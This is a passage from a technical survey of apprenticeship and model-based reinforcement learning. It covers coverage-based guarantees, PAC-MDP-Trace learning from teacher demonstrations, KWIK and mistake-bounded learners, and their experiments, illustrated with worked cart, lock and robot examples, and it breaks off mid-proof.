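Prior knowledge can rule out a decoy. If the agent knew that one of the two routes was worth 1, it could infer from the road's 0.5 that the bridge was better, and would cross it without optimism. However, Slivkins and colleagues point out that any reasonable algorithm succeeds when there are no decoys, so the greedy learner succeeds only on easy problems. They also find that the greedy learner fails on almost all instances of some standard problems, including bandits in which expected reward is a linear function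 of an action's known features.

The weaker benchmark may be enough for a user who only wants a helicopter that flies as well as a good pilot. The benchmark can also be higher than the teacher's own performance, because the proof only requires the initial model to be accurate for one good policy. Suppose a poor teacher wanders back and forth over the bridge and earns 0.1 on average. The traces still show that the bridge holds, and if they also cover the rest of the route, a greedy agent can cross and earn 1. To rely on this in general, we would have to change the algorithm's stopping test, which accepts any policy that does about as well as the teacher, or about 0.1 in this example.

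A learned model may also be useful for tasks that the teacher never demonstrated. *World Action Planner* (2026) theoretically compares imitation with model-based learning that explores. On a single task, imitation generally needs less data. When several tasks share dynamics but have different rewards, the model-based learner can use data from all of them, while an imitator can learn each task only from that task's teacher.

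### Mixing the teacher's data with the agent's own

Theorem 3 also assumes that some model in the agent's class is exactly right. Ross and Bagnell prove a guarantee without this assumption.

The method takes half of each round's data from the agent's current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as the teacher. After N rounds, the agent can use the best policy it has found.

Ross and Bagnell work with costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. Write J(π) for the expected total discounted cost of a policy π, π̂ for the best policy found, and π′ for any policy we want to compare it with. Their main theorem then states that

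J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) × W × (ε_model + ε_regret).

- ε_plan is the average amount by which the planned policies fall short of π′ in the learned models.
- ε_model is the error of the best single model in the class on the data from all rounds. For each state-action pair, the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next states.
- ε_regret measures how much worse the agent's successive models did than that best single model. With suitable online learning methods, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N or faster.
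- W = γC/(1 − γ)² converts prediction errors into errors in total cost, where C is the range of the cost of a single step.
- c(π′) is the coverage factor. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π′ visits the pair to how often the exploration source supplies it.

If the teacher crosses the bridge on one morning in ten, a policy that crosses every morning has a coverage factor of about 10. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, W is 90, so a model error of 0.001 could add 10 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.9 to a total cost that is at most 10. If the teacher never crosses the bridge, the factor is infinite, and the method isn't guaranteed to do as well as a policy that crosses. The method doesn't need a perfect model, but it does need a source that covers good behaviour.

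An agent that collects data only once, from the exploration source, has a weaker guarantee. Its bound uses the average of c(π′) and c(π̂) instead of c(π′) alone, and c(π̂) is infinite if the learned policy π̂ goes somewhere the source never does. Collecting half of the data from the current policy removes c(π̂) from the bound.

Ross and Bagnell saw this difference in their simulated helicopter experiments. They used three exploration sources: random points near the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its controls. In each of the two hovering tasks, the agent that collected data once did well with only one of the sources, while the mixed method did well with all three.

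The guarantee also helps the user diagnose failure. If planning works well and the source covers a good policy, then after enough rounds either the agent has found a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data well. If no model fits well, the user knows to try a richer class. But the user learns this only after the agent has run its policies in the real environment, so the method does not make failed trials less dangerous.

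### Fitting the model where it matters

A model with a low average error can still be wrong where errors matter most. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) gives an example in which only the choice in one early state has much effect on the total cost. The agent chooses between a model that is right only about that state and one that is wrong only about that state. Ordinary fitting selects the second because it makes fewer errors.

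To deal with this, Vemula and colleagues derive a new formula for how much worse the learned policy really is than the teacher's. Apart from constant factors, it is the sum of three quantities:

- the model's estimate of how much worse the learned policy's actions are than the teacher's, in the states that the teacher visits
- the model's error about the value of the next state, along the learned policy's real route
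- the same error along the teacher's real route.

All three use the learned policy's value under the model, which the agent can compute. An older formula, which Vemula and colleagues trace to Ross and Bagnell, also uses the teacher's policy's value under the model, which the agent can't compute if it doesn't know that policy.

The formula leads to two algorithms. The first, LAMPS, improves the policy only in states drawn from the exploration source, instead of finding the best policy for the whole model. The number of simulated steps can grow exponentially with the horizon for full planning, but it grows only polynomially for LAMPS. The second, LAMPS-MM, also evaluates a model by how accurately it predicts the value of the next state instead of the state itself.

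When Vemula and colleagues tested a small version of the two-model problem, Ross and Bagnell's method ended up always choosing the bad model, while LAMPS-MM came to choose the good one more often. On the simulated helicopter, LAMPS learned a better policy than Ross and Bagnell's method from the same amount of data, with far less computation.

LAMPS-MM partly answers the question in *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* about merging model fitting and planning. It still does them one after the other, but derives both from the same formula.

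Both algorithms still depend on coverage, LAMPS more heavily because the coverage factor in its bound multiplies the planning error as well as the model error. Vemula and colleagues therefore expect good policies only when prior knowledge of the task makes a good exploration source possible. LAMPS-MM is also hard to use on large problems because the agent has to evaluate its policy accurately in the learned model.

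### When good coverage is not enough

More recently, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study what coverage can achieve without an accurate model. Their learner has only a list of policies and looks for the best one on it, even if none is optimal for the task. It can start trials from a distribution that covers the states well. They measure coverage much as Ross and Bagnell do, but use the worst-covered policy on the list.

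In some tasks where this coverage ratio is only 6, the learner can still provably need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result applies to deterministic learners that must return a policy from the list and come within 1/16 of the best one, where total reward is at most 1.

The tasks are combination locks whose states look different on every visit, so the learner cannot tell whether it is still on the right path. The starting distribution also includes copies of the right path that no policy can reach from the normal start and that reverse the final reward. A quarter of the trials drawn from this distribution start on the right path, a quarter on a copy, and half in a state where the reward is a coin toss. A fixed sequence of actions that opens the lock earns 1 on the right path and 0 on a copy, so it succeeds half the time overall. Every other fixed sequence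 also succeeds half the time, so the rewards don't reveal whether a sequence opens the lock.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose guarantee is useful only if some model fits the data. It also does not directly describe learning from demonstrations, because a teacher who begins at the normal start cannot visit unreachable states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider starting distributions that the listed policies could produce. In that case, a standard method called policy search by dynamic programming can still need exponentially many trials, even if the list includes an optimal policy. This result applies only to that algorithm, and another might do better.

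*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of samples an agent needs when its policy class does not include the teacher's policy. Without further assumptions about the environment, no polynomial number of samples is guaranteed to be enough to find a policy close to the best in the class, even if the agent knows the reward function and can ask how well the teacher would do after any action in any state.

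*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) analyses agents that start with recorded data and then keep learning in the environment. Data that cover the optimal policy help most if the goal is a good final policy, but data that cover suboptimal policies also help if the goal is to keep regret low during learning.

With N0 recorded episodes and N1 new ones, the lowest achievable regret is of order N1/√(N0/C + N1), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C increases as the recordings' coverage gets worse. If N1 = 10,000 and N0/C = 30,000, the recordings halve this quantity. In the cart example, recorded trips along the road save an exploring agent the trials it would need to measure the road's value, but someone still has to cross the bridge to find out whether it holds.

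## Demonstrations given after the agent fails

In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) had the teacher demonstrate a task only after the agent had tried it and done badly. They proved that a polynomial number of these demonstrations is enough wherever a KWIK learner can learn the dynamics and rewards. It is also enough in some environments that no agent can learn efficiently on its own, such as combination locks.

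### The protocol

The agent follows its own policy from a start state s0 for at most H steps. If the teacher then believes it has a better policy for that episode, it gives a trace from the same s0. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's agent, this one has to learn the reward function as well as the dynamics. The protocol also has no stopping test, so the agent never finds out whether it performs as well as its teacher.

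Walsh and colleagues leave open how the teacher decides whether to give a demonstration. In their experiments, it gives one if the value of any of the agent's actions was more than ε below that of the teacher's choice in the same state, assuming the teacher's policy is followed afterwards. The demonstration still begins at s0, so it may never pass through the state where the agent went wrong. For example, if a cart turns off into a quarry and gets stuck, the teacher shows it the right road from the depot but doesn't show it how to get out of the quarry.

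An imperfect teacher may also interrupt an agent that is already doing better. To avoid counting such traces against the agent, Walsh and colleagues call a trace valid only if

V_T − ε > V_A,

where V_T and V_A are the real values, from s0, of the teacher's policy and of the policy the agent has just followed. Suppose the teacher always takes the toll road, worth 6, and the cart has learned to cross the bridge, worth 9. On a morning when the gate is shut, the teacher may well demonstrate the toll road, but that trace is not valid. If the cart never leaves the depot and earns nothing, a trace of the toll road is valid for any ε below 6.

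Under the step-by-step test, the teacher can give traces that fail this definition. With γ = 0.9, a mistake that lowers the value by 1 ten steps into the episode lowers the value at the start by only about 0.35. If ε = 0.5, the teacher steps in, but the trace is not valid. Walsh and colleagues' statement that an optimal teacher gives only valid traces is therefore not quite true of this test. Their theorem still holds because it counts only valid traces.

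An agent is PAC-MDP-Trace if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of valid traces it receives in its lifetime is at most a polynomial in the number of actions, Rmax, 1/(1 − γ) and the size of the environment's description. The bounds for particular environments also grow with 1/ε. The definition uses the size of the description rather than the number of states, which can be much larger. For example, a lock with 20 two-way tumblers has over a million settings, but a rule with 20 entries describes when it opens.

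The definition assumes that the teacher gives demonstrations. If the teacher never gave any, there would be no valid traces to count, and every agent would qualify. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the teacher's.

### Learners that always predict

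A KWIK learner has to answer ⊥ whenever it can't predict accurately. The trace protocol only needs a mistake-bounded predictor (MBP), which makes a prediction for every input and then observes the outcome, possibly with noise. A prediction that is off by more than ε is a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class of candidate functions.

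The learner does not need to know when it makes a mistake, and it often can't when outcomes are noisy. If it predicts that the gate is open on half of all days and the true figure is 90%, seeing the gate open one morning does not reveal the mistake.

An MBP learner can learn any class of functions that a KWIK learner can. It runs the KWIK learner and replaces each ⊥ with an arbitrary guess. The KWIK learner's other predictions are accurate, so the MBP learner makes at most one mistake per ⊥, or at most 185 for the gate in the earlier example. The KWIK learner's guarantee assumes that it sees outcomes only where it answered ⊥, so the MBP learner passes it only those outcomes.

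The same holds for classes that are learnable in the older mistake-bound framework, where the function has noise-free yes-or-no outputs and the learner finds out the true answer whenever it is wrong. Without noise, an observed outcome is the true answer, so a mistake-bound learner already meets the MBP definition.

Walsh and colleagues build on this with an agent that uses one MBP for transitions and another for rewards. The agent plans as if all the MBPs' predictions were true and follows the resulting exploitation policy. It updates both MBPs after every step, whether the step was its own or part of a trace.

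### Explore, exploit or explain

The proof that this agent is PAC-MDP-Trace compares four values, all from s0. V_A and V_T are the real values of the agent's and the teacher's policies, as before, and U_A and U_T are the values of the same two policies in the agent's learned model. We call a state-action pair known if the learners currently predict it accurately. E3 and R-max need a list of known pairs to run, but this agent has no such list, and only the proof refers to known pairs.

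If the learners' tolerances are small enough, the simulation lemma implies that a policy's value in the model can differ from its real value by more than ε/2 only if the policy, run in the real environment, has at least some probability p of meeting an unknown pair. The Explore-Exploit-Explain lemma then states that at least one of the following is true in every episode:

- Explore: the agent's own run meets an unknown pair with probability at least p.
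- Exploit: the agent's policy is at most ε worse than the teacher's.
- Explain: the teacher's trace, if it gives one, meets an unknown pair with probability at least p.

To prove it, suppose first that U_A and V_A differ by more than ε/2. The simulation lemma, applied to the agent's policy, then shows that the agent explores. Now suppose they differ by at most ε/2. If V_A ≥ V_T − ε, the agent exploits. The only remaining possibility is that V_A < V_T − ε. The agent chose the best policy in its model, so U_T cannot exceed U_A, and therefore

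U_T ≤ U_A ≤ V_A + ε/2 < V_T − ε/2.

The model's estimate of the value of the teacher's policy is more than ε/2 too low. The simulation lemma, now applied to the teacher's policy, implies that the teacher's trace is sufficiently likely to contain an unknown state-action pair, which is the Explain case.

The cart that tried the bridge once and found the gate shut has used the toll road ever since. Suppose that its teacher crosses the bridge and that ε = 2. The cart's policy is worth 6 both in the model and in reality, and the teacher's is worth 9 in reality. Since no policy in the model is worth more than 6, the model must be wrong about something on the teacher's route. After two traces in which the gate is open, the cart has seen it open on two mornings out of three. The bridge is now worth about 6.7 in the model, more than the toll road, so the cart crosses it without any optimism.

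So an agent learns that it overrated its own plan when the plan fails, and that it underrated the teacher's plan when it watches the teacher carry it out. Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations removed the underrating before learning began, so they only had to deal with overrating in their proof.

The bound on the number of traces comes from counting mistakes. Every encounter with an unknown pair is a mistake by one of the two learners, which together make at most M mistakes. An episode that ends in a valid trace is not an Exploit episode, so it has a probability of at least p of producing one of these mistakes. Walsh and colleagues write that this happens "with high probability", but p can be small. By the version of the simulation lemma given earlier, if errors on known pairs account for at most ε/4 of the difference in value, p is at least ε/(4HRmax). For ε = 1, H = 10 and Rmax = 1, this lower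 bound is 1/40.

A lemma from Strehl and colleagues applies here. If a coin lands heads with probability p, on the order of (k/p) ln(1/δ) tosses give at least k heads with probability 1 − δ. The number of valid traces is therefore at most of order (M/p) ln(1/δ), which is polynomial if M is. A more explicit bound, (2/p)(M + ln(1/δ)), is about 1,840 traces when M = 20, p = 1/40 and δ = 0.05. In a deterministic environment, a policy always produces the same run from the same start, so p = 1 and the agent receives at most M valid traces.

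M can be enormous when the learners have to estimate probabilities. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* sets the transition learner's tolerance to ε(1 − γ)²/(32γVmax) to get the accuracy that the lemma needs, where Vmax is the largest possible value. With ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and Vmax = 10, the tolerance is about 0.000035, and the KWIK bound for a single gate then allows about 1.5 billion mistakes. This bound is no better than Abbeel and Ng's Lemma 6 as a guide to how many demonstrations a noisy task needs.

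The theorem covers the two kinds of environment that Abbeel and Ng studied. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the KWIK bound is of order S²A/ε² for a table of S states and A actions, and n³/ε⁴ for linear dynamics with n dimensions. But exploring agents can learn both kinds efficiently without a teacher, so the protocol matters more for environments that they can't learn efficiently alone.

### A lock with twenty tumblers

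A lock with 20 tumblers, each either up or down, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. If only one setting opens it, an agent without a teacher needs about half a million attempts on average and may need to try them all. Each failure rules out only one setting, so a KWIK learner has to answer ⊥ ("I don't know") for every setting it hasn't tried. A single demonstration shows the agent the setting that works.

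The rule for opening such a lock is a conjunction, a list of yes-or-no facts (literals) that must all be true. Li and colleagues report that a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes on conjunctions of n variables, whereas a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) ⊥ answers or more. For n = 60, that is at most 61 mistakes, compared with roughly a billion ⊥ answers or more.

Only long conjunctions cause this problem. If the agent knows the rule involves at most three of 20 literals, there are no more than about 8,000 candidates. The agent can list them all, answer ⊥ when their predictions differ, and discard those that turn out wrong.

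### Crossing out literals

In the mistake-bound method for conjunctions, the learner starts with a list of every literal and predicts success only if all the literals on the list are true. Whenever an action succeeds, the learner crosses out every literal that was false at the time.

Suppose a robot has to learn when its gripper can lift a block. It observes five literals: the gripper is empty, the block is uncovered, the block is on the table, the lamp is lit, and the door is open. Lifting the block requires only the first two.

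| Example | False literals | Prediction | Outcome | Literals left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | door open | failure | success | gripper empty, block uncovered, block on table, lamp lit |
| 2 | block uncovered | failure | failure | no change |
| 3 | lamp lit | failure | success | gripper empty, block uncovered, block on table |
| 4 | block on table, door open | failure | success | gripper empty, block uncovered |
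| 5 | block on table, lamp lit, door open | success | success | no change |

A literal that the rule requires is true in every success, so the learner never crosses it out. The list therefore always contains the whole rule, and the learner is never wrong when it predicts success. It can err only by predicting failure when the outcome is a success. When that happens, at least one literal on the list was false, and the learner crosses it out. Every mistake shortens the list, so a learner that starts with five literals makes at most five mistakes, and one that starts with n makes at most n. In this example the learner made three, one for each irrelevant literal.

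Failures don't shorten the list. When several literals are false and the action fails, the learner can't tell which of them was to blame.

Some rules require a fact to be false, so the learner includes the negation of each fact as a separate literal. The lock then has 40 literals, an "up" and a "down" for each tumbler. After the first trace, the learner crosses out 20 of them, leaving the teacher's setting. If some tumblers are irrelevant, each later mistake removes at least one of their literals. As long as at least one tumbler matters, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes in total, which agrees with Walsh and colleagues' bound of n valid traces for the lock.

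The agent usually needs only one trace, because it can copy the teacher's setting of every tumbler, including the irrelevant ones. It would need another trace if an irrelevant tumbler were stuck in the other position one day, because its model would wrongly predict that the lock cannot open.

### Pessimism with and without a teacher

The conjunction learner predicts failure wherever it lacks data. Without a teacher, an agent using it starts with a model that predicts no setting will open the lock, so the planner has no reason to try any and the model never changes. R-max avoids this by being optimistic about untried actions.

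With a teacher, the same pessimism leads to the Explain case. The model underestimates the value of the teacher's policy, the agent does badly, and the teacher's trace contains the success that the model was missing. Pessimism also keeps the agent from ever planning an action in a situation where the action's conditions fail, as long as the rule really is a conjunction and the observations are noise-free.

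Other researchers have aimed for this property directly. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, a family of algorithms designed to learn models with which an agent can safely carry out its actions all the way to the goal. The paper's own method tracks every hypothesis about an action's conditions and effects that fits the demonstrations, whereas the crossing-out learner keeps only the most cautious of these.

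All of this depends on a teacher who keeps responding. If the teacher leaves too early, the agent stays stuck. Even a teacher who stays may have to demonstrate things the agent could easily have found out by trying them.

In one version, the agent asks for a trace when its pessimistic model contains no plan that could reach the goal. It does this by acting randomly for H steps, or by ending the episode if it can. Acting randomly is a poor way to ask for help in an environment with traps, because the agent may enter one.

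### What the agent must know in advance

The lock has one rule and one goal. For richer tasks, Walsh and colleagues use stochastic STRIPS, a notation that describes actions by their preconditions and possible effects. In a world of toy blocks, the action PutDown(B, To) requires that the gripper is holding B and that To is a block with nothing on top. If this precondition holds, then with probability 0.8 block B ends up on To and the gripper is empty, and with probability 0.2 nothing changes. One description covers every pair of blocks, so what the agent learns from one block applies to the others.

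*Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) showed that an agent cannot efficiently learn general STRIPS actions from raw experience, but can if a teacher provides solution traces on demand. The 2010 paper extends this result from deterministic actions to actions with uncertain effects. The agent must know the list of possible effects in advance, but not their probabilities or the preconditions. The environment must also give a distinctive failure signal whenever a precondition does not hold.

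The failure signal makes it possible to combine a conjunction learner, which predicts whether the precondition holds, with a KWIK learner, which estimates the probabilities of the effects. After each attempt, the agent sees either the failure signal or a next state, and this shows whether the precondition held and which data to pass on. If a failed precondition and an unlucky effect looked the same, the agent could not tell whether to correct the rule or the probability.

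The agent can't estimate the probabilities by simple counting because two effects can produce the same change. For example, an effect that paints a block and one that does nothing look identical when the block is already painted. The agent instead uses a form of linear regression that meets the KWIK standard. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh and Szita, 2012), first presented in 2009, describes this method.

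Learning the preconditions takes at most |A| × n traces, where |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of literals that could matter to each action. Four actions and ten literals would therefore take at most 40 traces. The KWIK bound for the probabilities is of order |A||Ω|³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where |Ω| is the number of possible effects.

The second extension covers deterministic object-oriented MDPs, in which each state consists of objects with attributes, such as a position. Each action has several conditions, each with its own effect. A robot that moves right might advance two squares on dry floor, one on icy floor and none when it faces a wall. The agent again knows the possible effects and has to learn the conditions, but it gets no failure signal and can't always tell which effect occurred. If the corridor ends at square 5 and the robot moves from 4 to 5, it could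 have been on either kind of floor, because the end of the corridor would cut a two-square move short.

Walsh and colleagues get around this by learning when each effect does *not* occur. The robot can't tell from the move from 4 to 5 which floor it was on, but it can tell that the "stay put" effect did not occur. That effect is absent exactly when one of the other conditions holds, so the agent has to learn an "or" of several conjunctions. It can rewrite this as a single conjunction of new literals, each an "or" of old ones. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is the same as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". The crossing-out method then works as before.

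The drawback is a much longer list. With 20 literals and an "or" of three conjunctions, there are up to 8,000 new literals, and each could lead to a mistake. The number is polynomial only because the number of effects is fixed. Walsh and colleagues left open whether the method extends to uncertain effects.

Knowing the possible effects beforehand is a substantial assumption. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015) point out in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations* that learning stochastic rules in full is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their robot starts without any actions and learns the rules with a greedy search, which needs few examples but may not find the best rules.

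### Experiments with taxis, blocks and a Lego robot

Walsh and colleagues tested the protocol on three small tasks in their 2010 paper. In the first, a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with walls has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to one of four destinations. The agent with a teacher received 4 to 7 traces in each trial and reached optimal behaviour sooner than DOORMAX, then the best exploring algorithm for object-oriented MDPs. To let DOORMAX compete, they made every effect unambiguous and gave both agents conjunction learners instead of the "or" method.

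The second task was a blocks world with three blocks and uncertain effects, averaged over 30 trials. Besides the normal actions for picking up and putting down blocks, which worked 80% of the time, there were unreliable copies that did nothing 80% of the time. Walsh and colleagues compared four agents:

- With an optimal teacher, the agent learned the preconditions, and to avoid the unreliable actions, from a single trace.
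- With a teacher who used the unreliable actions half the time, the agent also learned the preconditions quickly. It took longer to learn the probabilities, but in the end it performed optimally and so surpassed its teacher.
- An exploring KWIK agent that knew the preconditions from the start did about as well as the agent with the poor teacher.
- A KWIK agent that had to learn both the preconditions and the probabilities needed far more exploration than any of the others.

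The results were similar with four blocks, although the agent then needed two optimal traces.

For the third task, the taxi was a Lego Mindstorms robot. Subramanian and Littman (2010) report in *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans* that the passenger was a Rubik's Cube, an overhead camera tracked everything on a platform 40 inches square, and a person gave demonstrations by steering the robot from a laptop. The robot's movements were noisy, so Walsh and colleagues gave it all the conditions it might meet and let it learn the effects and their probabilities. Their theorems cover the reverse case, in which the agent knows the effects and learns the conditions.

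The teacher gave traces after each episode until the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starting positions. When the robot already knew how the border walls behaved, it had 6 conditions to learn about and needed 5 traces and 159 steps. When it also had to learn what happens near walls, it had 60 conditions and needed 10 traces and 516 steps. Ten times as many conditions took only twice as many traces and just over three times as many steps. Subramanian and Littman report that the robot in their demonstrations learned from a single trace, but it already knew the possible effects and learned the conditions.

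The robot results show that the protocol can work outside a simulator. Two successes are little evidence of reliability, since a robot that completes the task half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four. Walsh and colleagues report one pair of figures for each setting and do not compare their agent with another.

The exploring agents in the simulations had no traces. The comparisons therefore show that an agent with a teacher learns faster than one without, but they don't show that it uses its traces better than an imitator or an R-max agent would with the same traces. The most informative comparison is with the KWIK agent that knew the preconditions. It kept up with the agent that had a poor teacher, which suggests that this teacher mainly contributed the preconditions. The experiments also used only three or four blocks, so they can't show whether the advantage grows exponentially,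 as the theory predicts for long preconditions.

In all of these tasks, someone or something had to judge the agent's behaviour in each episode. Martínez and colleagues object to this burden on the teacher, so their robot instead requests a demonstration when it estimates that one would help significantly. It also analyses its rules and suggests to the teacher what is missing. They report that demonstrations and rule analysis together reduced exploration by up to 60% in some domains and improved the success ratio by 35% in others.

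## Dividing the work between the agent's exploration and the teacher

An agent that never explores on purpose can need far more demonstrations than its task requires. Suppose a mail robot starts each morning in a different one of 100 rooms and has four actions, which makes 400 state-action pairs. If its model predicts that untried actions do nothing, the robot uses only the doors that the teacher has steered it through. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Walsh and colleagues point out that the number of demonstrations then grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, |S||A|. An R-max robot would need no demonstrations, because it would try the doors itself. But R-max would fail on the lock with twenty tumblers, which one demonstration is enough to solve.

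Walsh and colleagues therefore built an agent that explores whatever it can learn efficiently by itself and learns the rest from the teacher. Its learner can output ⊥ ("I don't know") and may also make a limited number of mistakes.

### Trading mistakes for "I don't know"

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studied such learners for yes-or-no questions. In each round the learner answers yes, no or ⊥ ("don't know"), and then sees the true answer. It may make at most k mistakes and aims to answer ⊥ as rarely as possible. With k = 0 this is the KWIK standard.

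Allowing a learner one mistake can greatly reduce how often it must answer ⊥. On the twenty-tumbler lock with one working setting, a KWIK learner may answer ⊥ about a million times, but a learner allowed one mistake never has to. It predicts that every setting will leave the lock shut until it sees the one that opens it, and after that it predicts every setting correctly.

Most classes of rules fall between these extremes. Suppose the learner has a list of a million candidate rules, one of which is true, and may make one mistake. For each question, it counts the candidates that give yes and those that give no. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 candidates, the learner gives the larger group's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 candidates remain, and the learner can avoid another mistake by answering ⊥ whenever their answers differ. If the smaller group has at least 1,000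 candidates, the learner answers ⊥, and the true answer eliminates at least 1,000 of them. This can happen at most 1,000 times, so the learner needs no more than about 2,000 ⊥ answers, compared with 999,999 if it must make no mistakes.

For k mistakes and |H| candidates, the bound on the number of ⊥ answers is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). With a million candidates, that is 300 for two mistakes and about 126 for three. If twenty mistakes are allowed, the learner never needs ⊥, because it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and eliminate at least half of them each time it is wrong. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where extra eggs reduce the number of drops needed just as extra mistakes reduce the number of ⊥ answers.

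The drawback is that the learner has to go through the whole list, which is usually exponentially long. For disjunctions, rules that hold if at least one of several facts is true, Sayedi and colleagues found faster methods. Suppose a loading door has twelve switches, some of which are wired to it, and it opens if at least one wired switch is on. The learner sorts the switches into wired, unwired and undetermined. It is sure of the outcome if a switch it knows to be wired is on, or if only unwired ones are on. Otherwise:

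- If exactly one undetermined switch is on, it answers ⊥, and the outcome settles whether that switch is wired.
- If two or more are on, it predicts that the door will open. If the door stays shut, all of them are unwired.

Each ⊥ settles one switch, and each mistake settles at least two. With n switches, the learner therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it answers ⊥ at most n − 2M times. For the door, it makes at most six mistakes, while an ordinary mistake-bound learner might make twelve. A more elaborate version, which also tracks pairs in which at least one switch must be wired, makes at most n/3 mistakes and answers ⊥ at most 3n/2 − 3M times.

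Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) showed in *Learning Disjunctions* that a learner can reduce its mistakes to any fixed fraction of n while its ⊥ answers grow only in proportion to n. But if its mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, its ⊥ answers must grow faster than any polynomial. The same results hold for conjunctions, because negating every fact and the outcome turns an "and" rule into an "or" rule. So a learner cannot learn long preconditions efficiently without making some mistakes.

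These results all assume that the true rule is on the learner's list. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class of rules under this assumption. It also shows that, for some classes, if the true rule differs from the best rule on the list on up to l inputs, any learner that answers ⊥ only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. Being able to say "I don't know" therefore gives little protection when the programmer has chosen the wrong class.

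### Reporting an expected value

Walsh and colleagues extended the framework to noisy outcomes and called the extension KWIK-MBP. A KWIK-MBP learner has one polynomial bound, K, on its ⊥ answers and another, M, on its mistakes. An ordinary KWIK learner is the special case where M = 0, and a mistake-bounded predictor (MBP) is the case where K = 0. An agent can combine the two types, for instance by using an MBP to learn an action's preconditions and a KWIK learner for the probabilities of its effects.

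The agent has one KWIK-MBP learner for transitions and one for rewards. In every episode:

1. The agent builds a model from its learners' answers. It fills in each ⊥ optimistically, as R-max does with untried actions, and trusts every other prediction.
2. It computes the best policy in this model and reports that policy's value in the model, U_A, to the teacher.
3. The teacher knows the real value of its own policy, V_T, from the same starting state. It gives a trace if U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε, and the agent updates its learners.
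4. The agent then acts until the episode ends, updating its learners and planning again after each step.

Here k is a number, at least 2, that sets how accurate the model has to be, and no longer counts permitted mistakes. The learners' tolerances are tight enough that, wherever their predictions are accurate, a policy's value in the model is within ε/k of its real value.

If V_T = 10 and ε = 1, the agent's policy is good enough when its real value is at least 9. The teacher gives a trace if the report is below 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 with k = 2, or below 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 with k = 4. An accurate report can be too high by at most 0.5 with k = 2 and 0.25 with k = 4, so an accurate report at either threshold means a real value of at least 9.

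A larger k avoids some unnecessary traces. With k = 2, the teacher gives a trace to an agent that reports 9.4, even though its policy may be worth 9.9. With k = 4, an agent with an accurate report receives no trace if its policy is worth 9.5 or more. But doubling k halves the learners' allowed error, which quadruples the KWIK bound for estimating a probability. Walsh and colleagues say that a larger k can raise or lower the number of traces, depending on the problem.

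### Why poor performance is not enough of a signal

A teacher who watches the agent and steps in whenever it does badly, as in the earlier protocol, wastes traces. Walsh and colleagues use disjunctions to explain why. At the loading door, the agent turns on a few switches, expects the door to open, and finds it shut. Each failure rules out some switches, so the agent will soon find a wired one without help. But a teacher who sees only the failures will demonstrate anyway.

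The teacher can use the agent's reported value to tell this agent from one that is stuck. The agent at the door reports a high value because its model predicts success, so the teacher leaves it alone. An agent with a pessimistic conjunction learner reports a low value when it is standing before the lock, so the teacher gives it a trace.

Walsh and colleagues call the successes in the door demonstrations useless to the learner, which is a slight overstatement. If the teacher turns on a single undetermined switch and the door opens, the agent learns that the switch is wired and can copy the teacher from then on. The demonstration would save the agent a few failures, but Walsh and colleagues want to save the teacher's time, which they consider far more valuable than the agent's steps.

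They build this judgement into their measure of success. A step is poor if the agent takes it while its policy is more than ε worse than the teacher's. A teacher interaction bound is how many episodes with a teacher trace are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to keep the number of poor steps polynomial between traces and after the last one. Any PAC-MDP-Trace bound is also a teacher interaction bound, but the best teacher interaction bound can be much lower, and for the mail robot it is zero.

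### Why only pessimistic mistakes cost traces

A mistake is pessimistic if it makes the model undervalue some policy by more than ε/k. The cart made one when it found the gate shut on its only try and put the chance of an open gate at zero. Overestimating that chance would not be a pessimistic mistake. A ⊥ never causes a pessimistic mistake, because the agent replaces it with the best possible outcome.

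Walsh and colleagues prove that the agent's teacher interaction bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and P, the number of pessimistic mistakes its learners make. P is at most M and can be much smaller.

Consider an episode in which the teacher gives a trace. As in the Explore-Exploit-Explain lemma, the model's value for the teacher's policy, U_T, is at most U_A. Therefore

U_T ≤ U_A < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε ≤ V_T − ε/k,

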